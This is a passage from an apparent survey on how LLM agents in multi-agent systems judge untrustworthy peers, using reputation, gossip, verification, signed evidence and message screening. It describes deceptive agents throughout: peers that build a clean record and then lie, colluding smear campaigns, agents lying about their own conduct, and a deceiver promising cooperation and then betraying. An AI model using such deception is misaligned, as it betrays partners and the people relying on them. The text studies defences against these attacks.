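The method gained 9.7 and 6.6 points with deceptive peers. With honest peers it gained 2.5 points on one set and lost 0.3 on the other, a difference of one question out of 320. Its break-even share is therefore zero or close to it, far lower than any warning prompt's. This is probably because the agent can use a record, but not a warning, to identify which peers to discount.

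The conditions were favourable, though, because each group had a strong peer. In the deceptive setting that peer was always right, so an agent that read the record correctly could get every answer right by following it. The test sets were also small, with 90 questions in one and 40 in the other.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with the new method, and this time accuracy fell sharply. It fell by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two stages without any extra training. The researchers take this as proof that the models now act on the record. The drop also shows how to attack the models, since a peer that answers honestly for five rounds can then get a false answer accepted. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying on a peer that later fails or is compromised.

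A clean record should reassure the agent less when a bad peer could easily have produced it. Suppose a fifth of peers are bad and good peers are always right. If bad peers are right half the time by chance, the probability that one gives five right answers in a row is 1/32, so the chance that a peer with such a record is bad falls from 20% to under 1%. If bad peers deliberately give right answers until lying benefits them, both kinds of peer are equally likely to produce the record, and the chance that the peer is bad stays at 20%. To guard against such deception, the agent would need to check the claim itself, or rely less on any record when more is at stake.

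### Stubbornness and selective distrust in groups

In a group, a false claim can also reach an agent through honest peers that have come to believe it. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this spread with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists use to explain how people revise their opinions in discussion. Each agent *i* holds a belief *b*<sub>i</sub>, a probability for each possible answer, and updates it every round:

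*b*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = *γ*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *γ*<sub>i</sub>)*α*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *γ*<sub>i</sub>)(1 − *α*<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>(*t*)

The first term pulls the agent back to its initial belief *s*<sub>i</sub>, with a strength *γ*<sub>i</sub> that the researchers call stubbornness. The second keeps part of its belief from the previous round, in proportion to *α*<sub>i</sub>. The third moves it towards its neighbours' beliefs, giving each neighbour *j* a weight *w*<sub>ij</sub>, and these weights sum to 1. Abedini and colleagues report that this rule closely matches how groups of language models change their answers, across several model families and in both star-shaped and fully connected networks.

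A small example shows what the rule implies. Take four honest agents that start out certain of the right answer and one attacker that never changes its mind. Everyone talks to everyone, each honest agent gives the attacker weight *w*, and *α* is zero. Over many rounds, the honest agents' confidence in the right answer settles at

*γ* / (*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*w*).

If *γ* is zero, this is zero for any positive *w*, so a single attacker eventually wins over the whole group. Raising *α*, which makes an agent keep more of its latest belief, would only delay this. A lasting attachment to its initial judgement protects the agent, as does a low weight on the attacker.

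The same formula can measure the downside of stubbornness. In this version, an honest expert that knows the right answer and holds firm replaces the attacker, and the other four agents start out wrong. The table gives the four agents' eventual confidence in the right answer in each case. With equal weights, *w* is one quarter.

| Policy of the four agents | With an attacker | With an honest expert |
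|---|---|---|
| Low stubbornness (*γ* = 0.1), equal weights | 31% | 69% |
| High stubbornness (*γ* = 0.5), equal weights | 80% | 20% |
| Low stubbornness, suspect's weight cut to 0.05 | 69% | 69% if the expert is not a suspect, 31% if it is |

Stubborn agents resist the attacker well, but their stubbornness also makes them ignore the expert. Agents that give less weight to an agent they suspect get most of the protection and still learn from an expert they don't suspect. Adding honest agents also helps, because it dilutes the attacker's influence. With low stubbornness and equal weights, confidence settles at 53% with ten honest agents and 31% with four, but this requires running more than twice as many agents.

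Abedini and colleagues reach the same ranking. They judge larger groups too expensive and high stubbornness too harmful to consensus. They propose a defence that adjusts each agent's trust in the others during the discussion. They report that this defence makes attacks much less successful while preserving the group's ability to cooperate, even when attackers adapt to it.

The last cell of the table shows the risk of such a defence. If the agents wrongly suspect the expert, their confidence in the right answer ends up at 31%, less than half of what it would have been if they had suspected nobody. To distrust selectively, agents therefore need evidence of which member to distrust, and an agent that has just joined a group has no record of its own to consult.

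## Reputation passed on by others

An agent with no record of a partner can use what other agents have seen. In indirect reciprocity, an agent treats a stranger according to how the stranger treated others, so helping one partner earns help from the next. This can sustain cooperation even between agents that never meet twice and so can't use their own past interactions to decide how to treat each other.

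The donation game shows when it works. In each encounter, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, and the two never meet again. Suppose that an agent alternates between the two roles, values each turn at *γ* times the one before, and expects everyone to refuse it once it has refused anybody. If it donates whenever it is the donor, its total payoff is −*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* and so on, which adds up to

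(*γb* − *c*) / (1 − *γ*²).

An agent that refuses to donate gets nothing from then on, so donating is at least as good as refusing whenever *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, this holds for any *γ* of 0.2 or more.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), who derive this condition in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, also prove that donors always do best by refusing in two cases. The first is when only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did, because nobody else can respond to it. The second is when the agents know which encounter is the last. The last donor has nothing to gain from a good reputation, so it refuses. The donor before it then has nothing to gain either, and so on back to the first encounter.

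### What the record has to contain

A first-order record lists only what an agent did, while a higher-order record also includes whom the agent did it to and whether that party deserved it. Only a higher-order record can distinguish punishing a cheat from harming an agent that did nothing wrong.

Suppose twenty agents play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. Nineteen cooperate with anyone whose record is clean and defect against anyone who has ever defected. The other always defects, so it gets a mark on its record in the first round. Its second partner sees the mark and defects, and so gets a mark too. In the third round, the partners of both marked agents defect and are marked. The number of marked agents can double every round, so by the end of the fifth round there may be sixteen, fifteen of which defected only against marked agents.

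An agent that expects refusing a cheat to damage its own record does better to cooperate with the cheat, so nobody has a reason to punish cheats. The strategy that Zhu and colleagues use in their proof for gossip has this weakness. Donors refuse any recipient reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal without giving the reason. A donor with a clean record that meets a cheat would rather lose 1 point by cooperating than lose all its future benefits by refusing.

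The standard remedy is a norm called standing. Every agent starts out good and becomes bad only by defecting against a good partner. In the example above, the cheat would be the only agent labelled bad, however many rounds were played. But to apply the norm, an agent has to know whether its partner's past partners were good, which depends on how they had treated their own partners, and so on back to the start.

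*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theoretical work on such rules, which finds that first-order scoring is unstable under evolution, second-order rules that allow for justified punishment can be stable, and more elaborate rules add almost nothing.

### Four arrangements compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models can use reputation in practice, and compared it with three other arrangements that can make cooperation pay. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the public goods game, traveller's dilemma and trust game described in the previous section. The arrangements were:

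- Repetition. The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
- Reputation. Players change partners every round and see each new partner's last three rounds. In the higher-order version, they also see the earlier rounds of that partner's partners, and of the partners of those.
- Mediation. A player can hand its move to a mediator, whose published plan depends on how many players do so.
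- Contracts. Players can sign an agreement that attaches payments to particular moves. It takes effect only if everyone signs.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which to use.

The table shows the average payoffs, rescaled so that 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
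|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one round) | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| First-order reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Higher-order reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the unmodified one-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions and scored −13% on average as a result, worse than if everyone had defected. Repeating the games recovered more than half of the gains from cooperation, but much of that improvement disappeared when the partners changed every round, even though the players could see their new partners' records.

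In the reputation games, the models used the records to punish, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But a good reputation helped an agent very little, because the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Partners had no history only in the first round, when every agent was new, so this result doesn't show that newcomers would do well in an established group.

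More surprisingly, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, even though a good reputation is then worth less. In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order records, the models achieved 54% of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%.

Higher-order records did worse than first-order ones in all four games, although in theory they should do better. The gap was clear in the trust game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is probably noise. When Tewolde and colleagues repeated that game with other history lengths and chances of continuing, higher-order records did better in two of the five settings. The models may have processed the nested lists of who had played whom poorly. The records also covered only three rounds, whereas the standing norm needs the full history.

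### Why mediators and contracts worked better

Mediators and contracts reduce the need to judge the partner. Suppose that a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one does. A player that delegates gets 2 points if its partner also delegates and 1 point if its partner defects. Defecting would get it 1 point in either case, so delegating is never worse and its break-even share is zero.

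A contract can go further by making a player that defects pay its partner 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, in which higher-scoring models gradually became more common. Average payoffs rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% in the one-round games. They didn't run this test for reputation because partners changed during those games, so there was no table of match-ups to work from.

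The agent still has to be vigilant about the terms. A mediator that cooperates even for a lone delegator leaves that player with 0 points against a defector. Contracts can also move points from one signatory to another. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned under universal defection, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 for full cooperation. Claude's result varied a lot between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Both arrangements also need someone to reliably carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments, and agents from different owners may not have anyone to do this.

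### Scores, gossip and the choice of partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), built a reputation system called RepuNet for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. It works in four steps:

1. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It also updates an assessment of itself.
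2. If the encounter left it satisfied or dissatisfied enough, it chooses another agent and gossips about the partner.
3. The listener rates the gossip for credibility, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much past gossip turned out to be unreliable, and then updates its own assessment.
4. Each agent decides whether to keep its link to the agent it has just assessed. The links affect who meets whom later.

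The researchers tried this in the prisoner's dilemma, in a voluntary scheme to save energy, and in an investment game where a trustee can break its promise about sharing the returns. They then removed parts of the system. These are the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
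|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputation scores | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Without the gossip, results fell by only 2 to 4 points, about as much as they varied between runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from agents' assessments of partners they had met themselves and from being free to drop bad ones. RepuNet is good evidence that choosing partners by reputation helps, but only weak evidence that reputation passed on by others does.

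Free riders fared badly under RepuNet, where agents with high scores formed dense clusters and those with low scores lost their links. Ren and colleagues didn't test honest newcomers, because all 20 agents started together without links. The design would probably put newcomers at a disadvantage, because an agent can respond to gossip by cutting an existing link but not by forming one with an agent it has never met.

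About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which Ren and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents, unlike humans, prefer to praise. But 85% of agents were taking part by the end, so accurate gossip would also have been mostly positive.

### Public gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip more directly. In their system, ALIGN, nine agents played the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. Each pair met once, for 36 encounters in total, and each agent was the donor four times. After each encounter, the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent could read all the messages. The prompt described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

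The table shows how often donors cooperated, averaged over five runs. In the first two columns, the prompt said that the game would continue indefinitely. In the third, it gave the number of rounds.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
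| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Most of the models cooperated when a good reputation was worth having and refused when it wasn't, much as the theory predicts. This makes gossip effective, but it also means that agents may stop cooperating when they know a job is nearly over. GPT-4o mini cooperated either way, which would make it easy to exploit near the end.

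The results depend on the game. When Zhu and colleagues had five agents play a version in which both partners chose at once, DeepSeek in reasoning mode still cooperated every time, but Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time. The format of the gossip also mattered. When recipients could send only a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the prompt explained which number was good, and even then some models did worse than with free text.

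Part of the effect may come from the prompt. With gossip switched on, it included a notice that a message about the donor would stay on a permanent log and might affect how others treated them, which could lead donors to cooperate without reading any gossip. But agents did respond to the content of the gossip. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never gossiped, the others wrote mostly negative messages about it and helped it less as its refusals accumulated.

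### Dependence on altruists

In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described half of the agents as altruistic and cooperative. The system still changed the behaviour of the other, self-interested half. If all agents played equally often, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time for the overall rate to reach 93%. Without the system, even the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time. But the experiment can't show whether cooperation would have started without the altruists.

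Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learners starting from scratch, with public reputations, did not begin to cooperate until the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward. Their own learner needed neither, but it joined a population that already followed a fixed norm. ALIGN gives better evidence that language models can start cooperating without altruists, since six of its eight models never cooperated until they could gossip. These models had presumably learned about reputation from their training data, which a learner starting from scratch can't do.

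### False gossip

Of the three experiments with language models, only ALIGN put deliberate liars among the gossipers. The records in CoopEval were always true. RepuNet's agents rated gossip for credibility, but Ren and colleagues didn't plant any liars, so the ratings weren't really tested.

One report from an unknown witness is not enough to identify a cheat. Suppose a share *p* of agents always defect and always lie, criticising honest agents and praising other cheats, while everyone else cooperates and tells the truth. A criticism then comes either from an honest witness about a cheat or from a liar about an honest agent. Both cases have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so a single criticism is right half the time, however many liars there are. If a fifth of the agents are liars, a second criticism from a different witness raises the chance that the target is a cheat to 80%, and a third raises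 it to 94%. One criticism and one message of praise cancel out, leaving the chance at 20%.

An agent can improve on this by working out which witnesses to believe. In ALIGN, no agent meets the same cheat twice, so being cheated can't help an agent protect itself from that cheat later. But the agent does learn that anyone who praised the cheat was unreliable, and it has reason to doubt the cheat's own messages.

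Zhu and colleagues tested this with two colluders that always defected, praised each other and published false criticism of the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. In another test, donors could publish false accounts of their own conduct. Most models continued to cooperate, while some weaker ones defected and lied about it, which lowered their own payoffs in the long run.

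Earning more than the colluders is a weak test, because it doesn't show how often the regular agents refused each other because of the smears. In the donation game, a donor that wrongly refuses a good recipient keeps 1 point and deprives the recipient of 5, so a self-interested donor has little reason to check whether a criticism is true. The donor's only penalty is the message that the recipient then publishes, and a group that believes the smear may think the recipient deserved the refusal.

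### New names

A cheat can also escape a bad record by returning under another name. Agents kept the same identity throughout CoopEval and RepuNet, and in ALIGN's main experiments, so those results don't show how well reputation works when agents can change names.

How the group treats strangers determines how much a cheat gains by changing its name. If donors help everyone without a record, a cheat that changes its name every time it refuses to donate gets the full benefit each time. The group could instead refuse newcomers until they have donated *k* times. A cheat would then give up *kc* for each new name, collect *b* once, and refuse at its next turn as donor. The cheat gains nothing overall if *kc* is at least *b*, which takes five donations when each donor gives up 1 and each recipient gains 5.

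Honest newcomers go through the same probation, and each loses 25 points by missing five benefits. In a game as short as ALIGN's, where each agent was the recipient only four times, the probation would outlast the game. Charging for new names would shorten it. With a fee of 3 points, two donations would be enough to make the cheat's scheme unprofitable, and an honest newcomer would lose 13 points instead of 25.

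## Checking claims before relying on them

Reputation and past conduct help an agent guess whether a partner is telling the truth, while checking a claim gives it evidence about the claim itself. For example, an agent that reruns a test suite doesn't need to know whether the partner that reported a pass is honest, has just changed its name, or has been truthful so far in order to lie later.

Checking claims takes money and time, and sometimes damages goodwill. Chu and Huang cite research on people in which intrusive oversight undermined a collaborator's effort. An agent that redid all of its partner's work would not need a partner, so it has to choose which claims to check.

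### What a check is worth

The value of information is how much an agent expects a check to reduce its later losses, before subtracting the check's price. A check is worth buying only if this value is higher than the price.

Suppose a partner hands over work that is faulty with probability *p*. The agent loses 20 points if it relies on faulty work and 5 if it redoes the work. Without a check, the agent should rely on the work if *p* is below one quarter and redo it otherwise. A check that finds every fault would let it redo only the faulty work, for an expected loss of 5*p* points.

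- If *p* is 10%, relying costs 2 points on average and checking first costs 0.5, so the check is worth 1.5.
- If *p* is 25%, relying and redoing both cost 5 and checking first costs 1.25. The check is worth 3.75, the most it can be.
- If *p* is 0% or 100%, the agent already knows what to do and the check is worth nothing.

A weaker check can be worthless even when the agent is unsure, because the result may not change what the agent does. Suppose the check finds only half of all faults and *p* is 50%. If it finds a fault, the agent redoes the work. If it finds none, the chance of a fault drops to a third, which is still above one quarter, so the agent redoes the work anyway.

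The same reasoning applies to evidence an agent gets without paying for a check. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent assigns three jobs: a small one in area X, one in area Y and a large one in area X. It can delegate each job to a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner's skill in X is unrelated to its skill in Y. If the partner succeeds at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the backup's fee of 3.50. If the partner fails, the expected cost of delegating rises to 5.88 and the agent should buy the backup. An agent that hadn't seen the first result would always buy the backup for the last job, so seeing it lowers the expected cost of that job by 0.23, from 3.50 to 3.27. The result in Y is worth nothing for that decision, and an agent that became warier after a failure in Y would pay for a backup it didn't need.

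### Do agents buy the right checks?

Chu and Huang built 324 such scenarios covering 23 kinds of collaboration. Each scenario has three decisions in a row, and they scored each choice against the best one available.

In 74 of the scenarios, the agent relied on two partners, one of which might later be replaced. Before work began, it could pay to test either partner or neither. Testing was worth the fee in 42 of these scenarios and wasteful in the other 32.

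| Model | Best choice at all three stages, all 324 scenarios | Bought a wasteful test (of 32) | Skipped a worthwhile test (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

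(An answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario. This happened mostly to DeepSeek and Qwen, so their scores in the first column understate their judgement.)

Claude Sonnet 5 skipped 3 of the 32 wasteful tests and 2 of the 42 worthwhile ones, so it bought tests almost regardless of their value. It would have scored well in a study that recorded only how often it caught bad partners. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 wasteful tests had zero value, so they would have been pointless even if free.

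The other wasteful tests had some value, but less than their fee. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The test would lower the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, so buying it raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought it. The error adds only 2.5% to the total, and Gemini made the best choices afterwards, so reviewing the final outcome would probably not reveal it.

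Some models that overpaid for tests also ignored cheaper evidence. In one scenario, an agent could book the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser alone. Booking both was slightly cheaper at first (1.837 against 1.860), but it would reveal only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option that was cheaper at first in 14 of 15 scenarios of this kind. Seven of them had a counterpart in which a paid audit provided the same sort of evidence, and Sonnet made the best choice in all seven counterparts. Sonnet seems to recognise evidence when the prompt labels it as a check, but not when it comes from the way the work is divided.

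To test whether the models chose badly because they misjudged their partners, Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios and told the models the exact probability of each state their partners could be in. Among the 396 decisions where a model had seen the same history and given a readable answer both times, this corrected 18 errors and introduced 10 new ones. GPT-6 Luna fixed four of its six errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Each model played each scenario only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Most decisions were already correct, leaving little room for improvement, but the result suggests that better estimates of a partner's reliability won't be enough to prevent errors. A program could do the remaining arithmetic, as the vigilance harness did for advice, if someone supplies the costs.

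### Checking less as a partner proves reliable

Three decisions give a partner little time to build a track record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) followed teams over about eleven games and measured trust by how much an agent paid to check. Three copies of one model played with a scripted partner. Each player knew the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escaped if a player submitted all four answers correctly. A player could spend one of its four coins to see another player's puzzle and solve it. A player who submitted a wrong answer died, but if nobody submitted, the game eliminated someone at random. Survivors of a successful escape kept their unspent coins.

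Some models check more than others regardless of their partner, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The survival rates in the last column come from all runs in which the scripted partner made at least one mistake.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 84% |
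| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 44% |

Four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85% when the partner was always right. One mistake by the partner in the first game undid some or all of that reduction in most models, but it didn't change how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked.

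The models also differed in whom they checked. After one mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had made it, compared with 7% without memory. The two Claude models still spread their checks over the whole team after one mistake, but after two in a row they aimed more than half at the partner responsible. Two mistakes four games apart had much less effect. Chen points out that an agent simply counting mistakes wouldn't behave like this. The behavior may still be reasonable, since a lasting fault would produce consecutive mistakes.

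Constant checking can hurt performance, as Gemini 2.5 Flash illustrates. Even with a partner that was always right, it kept an average of 0.86 coins per game, while GPT-5.1 kept 3.80. In the runs with mistakes, 99% of its deaths came from nobody submitting an answer and only 1% from a wrong one. Checking may not have caused the indecision, since a weaker model might be prone to both. But GPT-5.1 scored best on every schedule of mistakes, including three in a row at the start, so its light checking also worked when its partner was unreliable.

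### Evidence attached to the message

An agent doesn't have to check claims itself if the message comes with evidence that the sender couldn't have forged. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes such a system, called proof-carrying messages. In the main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The requesting agent says that Alice has approved refunds of up to $200, that the refund software passed its tests, and that it fetched the order from a particular website. Most existing safeguards verify who sent a message, which doesn't help if the sender is lying or has been hijacked.

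The system works as follows:

1. The sender's actions go through a signer, a separate service that the sender doesn't control. The signer records them in a log that nobody can alter without detection.
2. Another trusted program runs the important actions and reports the results to the signer. If the sender runs an action itself, the log marks the result as the sender's own report.
3. The sender attaches the relevant log entries to its message, and the signer signs the whole.
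4. The receiver's software checks the signatures and entries and labels each claim proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the sender's own report is never proven.

The system covers four kinds of claim: that a particular test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the sender reached a website, and that it wrote a file with particular contents. It can also attach a person's permission with limits on amount, purpose and time. An agent that passes the permission on can tighten the limits but not loosen them.

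Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, 712 of them lies of 16 kinds. It accepted 10 lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. Models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and all 712 of the same lies. All 10 accepted lies used real but outdated evidence. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed.

Of 83 ordinary honest messages, the system accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. A receiver that acted only on accepted messages would stop 98.6% of the lies and 17% of the honest messages. If believing a lie is as bad as refusing an honest message, this policy is worthwhile when more than about 15% of messages are lies. The 12 unproven messages omitted a setting that the sender could add before resending. If only the two rejections count as refusals, the 15% threshold falls to about 2%. These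 figures depend on the mix of lies, which Ghosh chose, and on honest senders using the expected format. The system rejected 18 of 35 other true messages written in unusual ways, such as giving an amount as 12000.0 instead of 12000.

The system marked 60 honest messages as unproven rather than false when their evidence was removed. A receiver can therefore still listen to honest partners that haven't adopted the system and decide how much to risk.

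Verification takes about a millisecond and the sender waits about a second for its evidence, so once the system exists, almost any check that could change a decision is worth making. The main work is setting up a signer and trusted programs that both sides accept, and anyone who compromises the signer can forge everything.

Proof that something happened doesn't show that the result still holds or that nothing else happened. A test command may also succeed because the sender set it up to run no meaningful tests. A receiver can reduce these risks by refusing old evidence and accepting only test commands it knows. But it can't use the system to verify an opinion. The malicious advisers in the car-buying task gave bad recommendations, and a perfect log of their actions wouldn't have shown which car was the best deal.

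### Screening messages without proof

When a message carries no proof, the receiver can still check its text for signs of trouble. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this using a language model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. They trained six small classifiers on these weights, one each for false statements, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. If any classifier's score was too high, the system blocked the message. For uncertain factual claims, it also consulted a model with web search.

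Across four sets of questions and three ways of connecting the agents, the screen caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of clean ones. Ratings from a model caught only 50% to 68% of malicious messages. The attention weights evidently contained information about malicious messages that the model's ratings did not reflect.

Most flags would still be false if malicious messages were rare, but blocking a clean message did little harm in these tasks. With no attack, the screen raised the groups' error rate by 2.2 percentage points on average. Under the three attacks that He and colleagues scored on a comparable scale, it lowered the rate by about 15 points. The screen would therefore reduce errors overall if more than about 13% of tasks were under attack. That figure comes mainly from Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, and may not hold for stronger models.

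The researchers also removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but the malicious agents misbehaved all the time. If an agent lied in only one message out of five, a screen with a catch rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 8% would flag only about 23% of its messages, so the rule would not remove it.

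Checking only the form of messages is even simpler. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a program between negotiating agents to check that each message followed the rules of the negotiation. The program made outcomes less variable, but an offer can follow every rule and still be dishonest. In a separate auction designed so that bidding one's true value is the best strategy, one model bid its true value in every trial and another in only 3.3% of trials.

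### Claims about ability

Agents also make claims about what they can do, and logs of past actions can't fully verify these. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that needs a summary of some contract clauses. It finds an agent that advertises this skill and gets back a fluent summary that mixes up which party owes what to whom. Current protocols let agents list their skills but not how often they perform them correctly, so good and bad providers can post identical advertisements.

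Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good from bad will pay only an average price. A provider that spends money to become reliable then earns no more than one that doesn't, so providers stop spending and quality falls.

Mittal shows that a test can reverse this if it is harder for bad providers to pass. Let *g* be the extra income from being thought reliable, and *c* the extra cost to an unreliable provider of passing the test. If the test costs reliable providers nothing, buyers can tell reliable providers from unreliable ones when *c* is greater than *g*. A test that anyone can pass by memorising the answers therefore doesn't help.

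Checks help even if they miss many errors. Suppose a provider gets a task right with probability *r*, and a check catches a fraction *v* of its errors, which someone then corrects. The chance of a correct result rises to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *v*).

The effect adds up when agents pass work down a chain, because every step has to be right. In a simulation with invented reliabilities of 55% and 92%, Mittal compared a five-step chain of unreliable, unchecked providers, which is right about 5% of the time, with a chain of reliable providers whose checks catch half of all errors, which is right more than 80% of the time. That comparison changes two things at once. The formula separates them:

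| Five-step chain | No checks | Checks that catch half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable providers (55%) | 5% | 28% |
| Reliable providers (92%) | 66% | 82% |

In this example, choosing better providers helps more than checking bad ones, although the agent may find the better providers by checking. The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. Agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes, and a checker built on one of those models may miss them.

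Occasional checks can also deter false claims. Suppose a provider gains *g* once from a false claim but, if caught, loses extra income of *g* in every later period, and that it values each period at *δ* times the one before. If the chance of being caught is *p*, its expected loss is roughly *δpg*/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds the gain when *p* is greater than (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. If *δ* is 0.9, a detection rate of about 11% is enough. If *δ* is 0.5 or less, no detection rate is high enough. A provider that can start again under a new name has little to lose whatever the value of *δ*.

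Deterrence works only on providers that know they are overclaiming. Mittal's model assumes that they do, but the paper is mainly concerned with agents that sincerely overestimate themselves. A penalty can't make such an agent more accurate until the agent learns that it was wrong, so the buyer still has to catch the errors.

### Promises about future conduct

An agent can test a partner's claim about its ability on a sample task, but it can't check a promise to cooperate on the next move before that move is made. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies such promises in a four-player stag hunt. Each player broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. Hunting a hare always earns 3 points. Hunting the stag earns 10 if all four players do it and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice when the other three are more than 30% likely to all hunt the stag.

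In some groups, the researchers replaced one player with a program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted a hare. Everyone hunted the stag in 77% of rounds in groups without the program, which was impossible in groups with it. In groups with the program, the other players chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, which was reasonable given the messages. That rate fell to 43% in the second round and averaged 50% over all five rounds, although choosing the stag never earned them anything.

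After the first betrayal, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-V3 usually switched to hunting hares for good, while Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B usually didn't. The models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, almost what an agent gets by losing the first round and hunting hares in the other four. The models that persisted earned 0.45. In the fifth round of one game, Qwen acknowledged that a player had repeatedly hunted hares, but took the group's cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust. GPT-4o, which played in later groups, often chose the hare in the first round, before anyone had betrayed it, which is a false alarm if the others are honest.

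Ignoring all the messages and always hunting hares is the simplest defence, but it earns only 3 points a round. Honest players average 1.5 points in groups with the deceiver and 8.0 in groups without it, so always hunting hares is worthwhile only if more than about 77% of groups contain a deceiver. Trusting the messages once and then responding to what the players do earns only 0.6 points a round less than always hunting hares when there is a deceiver, and it keeps the full benefit of cooperation when there isn't.

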